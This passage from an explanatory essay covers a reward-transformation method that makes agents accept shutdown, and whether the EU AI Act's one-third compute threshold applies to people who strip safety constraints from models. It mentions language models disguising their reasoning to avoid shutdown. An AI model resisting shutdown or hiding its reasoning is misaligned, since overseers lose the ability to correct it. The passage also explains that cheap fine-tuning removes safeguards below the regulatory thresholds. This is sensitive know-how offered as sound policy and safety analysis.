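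Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, because it might then not arrive. The detour to the button is worth 8 either way. The original agent goes straight to the target and refuses. With $\delta = 1$, the new rewards for going straight are 10 if the agent refuses and 11 if it accepts, and those for the detour are 8 if it refuses and 9 if it accepts. The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts any shutdown request.

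Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with the new goal performs as well as one with the original until an update request arrives. The method worked in simple grid worlds. A version that used only written instructions also greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a shutdown. The method suits a separate objective well because it can transform almost any reward function.

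The transformation doesn't determine who may send the corrections, so it needs something like a signature to identify the owner. It is also part of the objective, so anyone who can rewrite the objective can remove it. Once people hold their own copies of an agent, the developer can correct a copy only if its holder installs the update.

### Would the EU's threshold apply?

The law could hold people responsible for removing a constraint even if no technical measure stops them. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, but doesn't specify when a person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat modifiers as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indication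 of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

Methods that remove safety constraints with little compute fall far below these thresholds. For a given model, compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training data. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to use more than 5 trillion to pass the one-third mark. An attack that trains ten times on 100 examples of 500 tokens each uses 500,000 tokens, or one ten-millionth of that. Changing a weight in a planner's objective requires no training. Even an attacker who had to retrain a tenth of an agent to remove repeated constraints would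 stay well below a third.

The compute figure is only indicative, so a regulator could argue that removing a model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute it takes. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, and most fine-tuning won't qualify. Neither document is legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

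Some systems with a separate objective may fall outside these rules. The Commission generally applies them to models that took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train and can generate language, images or video, so a route planner or a drug-discovery program would probably not qualify. For hosted models, the Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the original provider made a modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

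The thresholds may change, since the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of compute thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Lowering the one-third figure slightly would make little difference to removals that use a ten-millionth of it. A rule aimed at such removals would have to be based on a modification's effect on the safeguards rather than the computing it takes.

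For now, the Act can address the easy removal of safety constraints more directly through the original developer. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, even if they release the weights openly. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.
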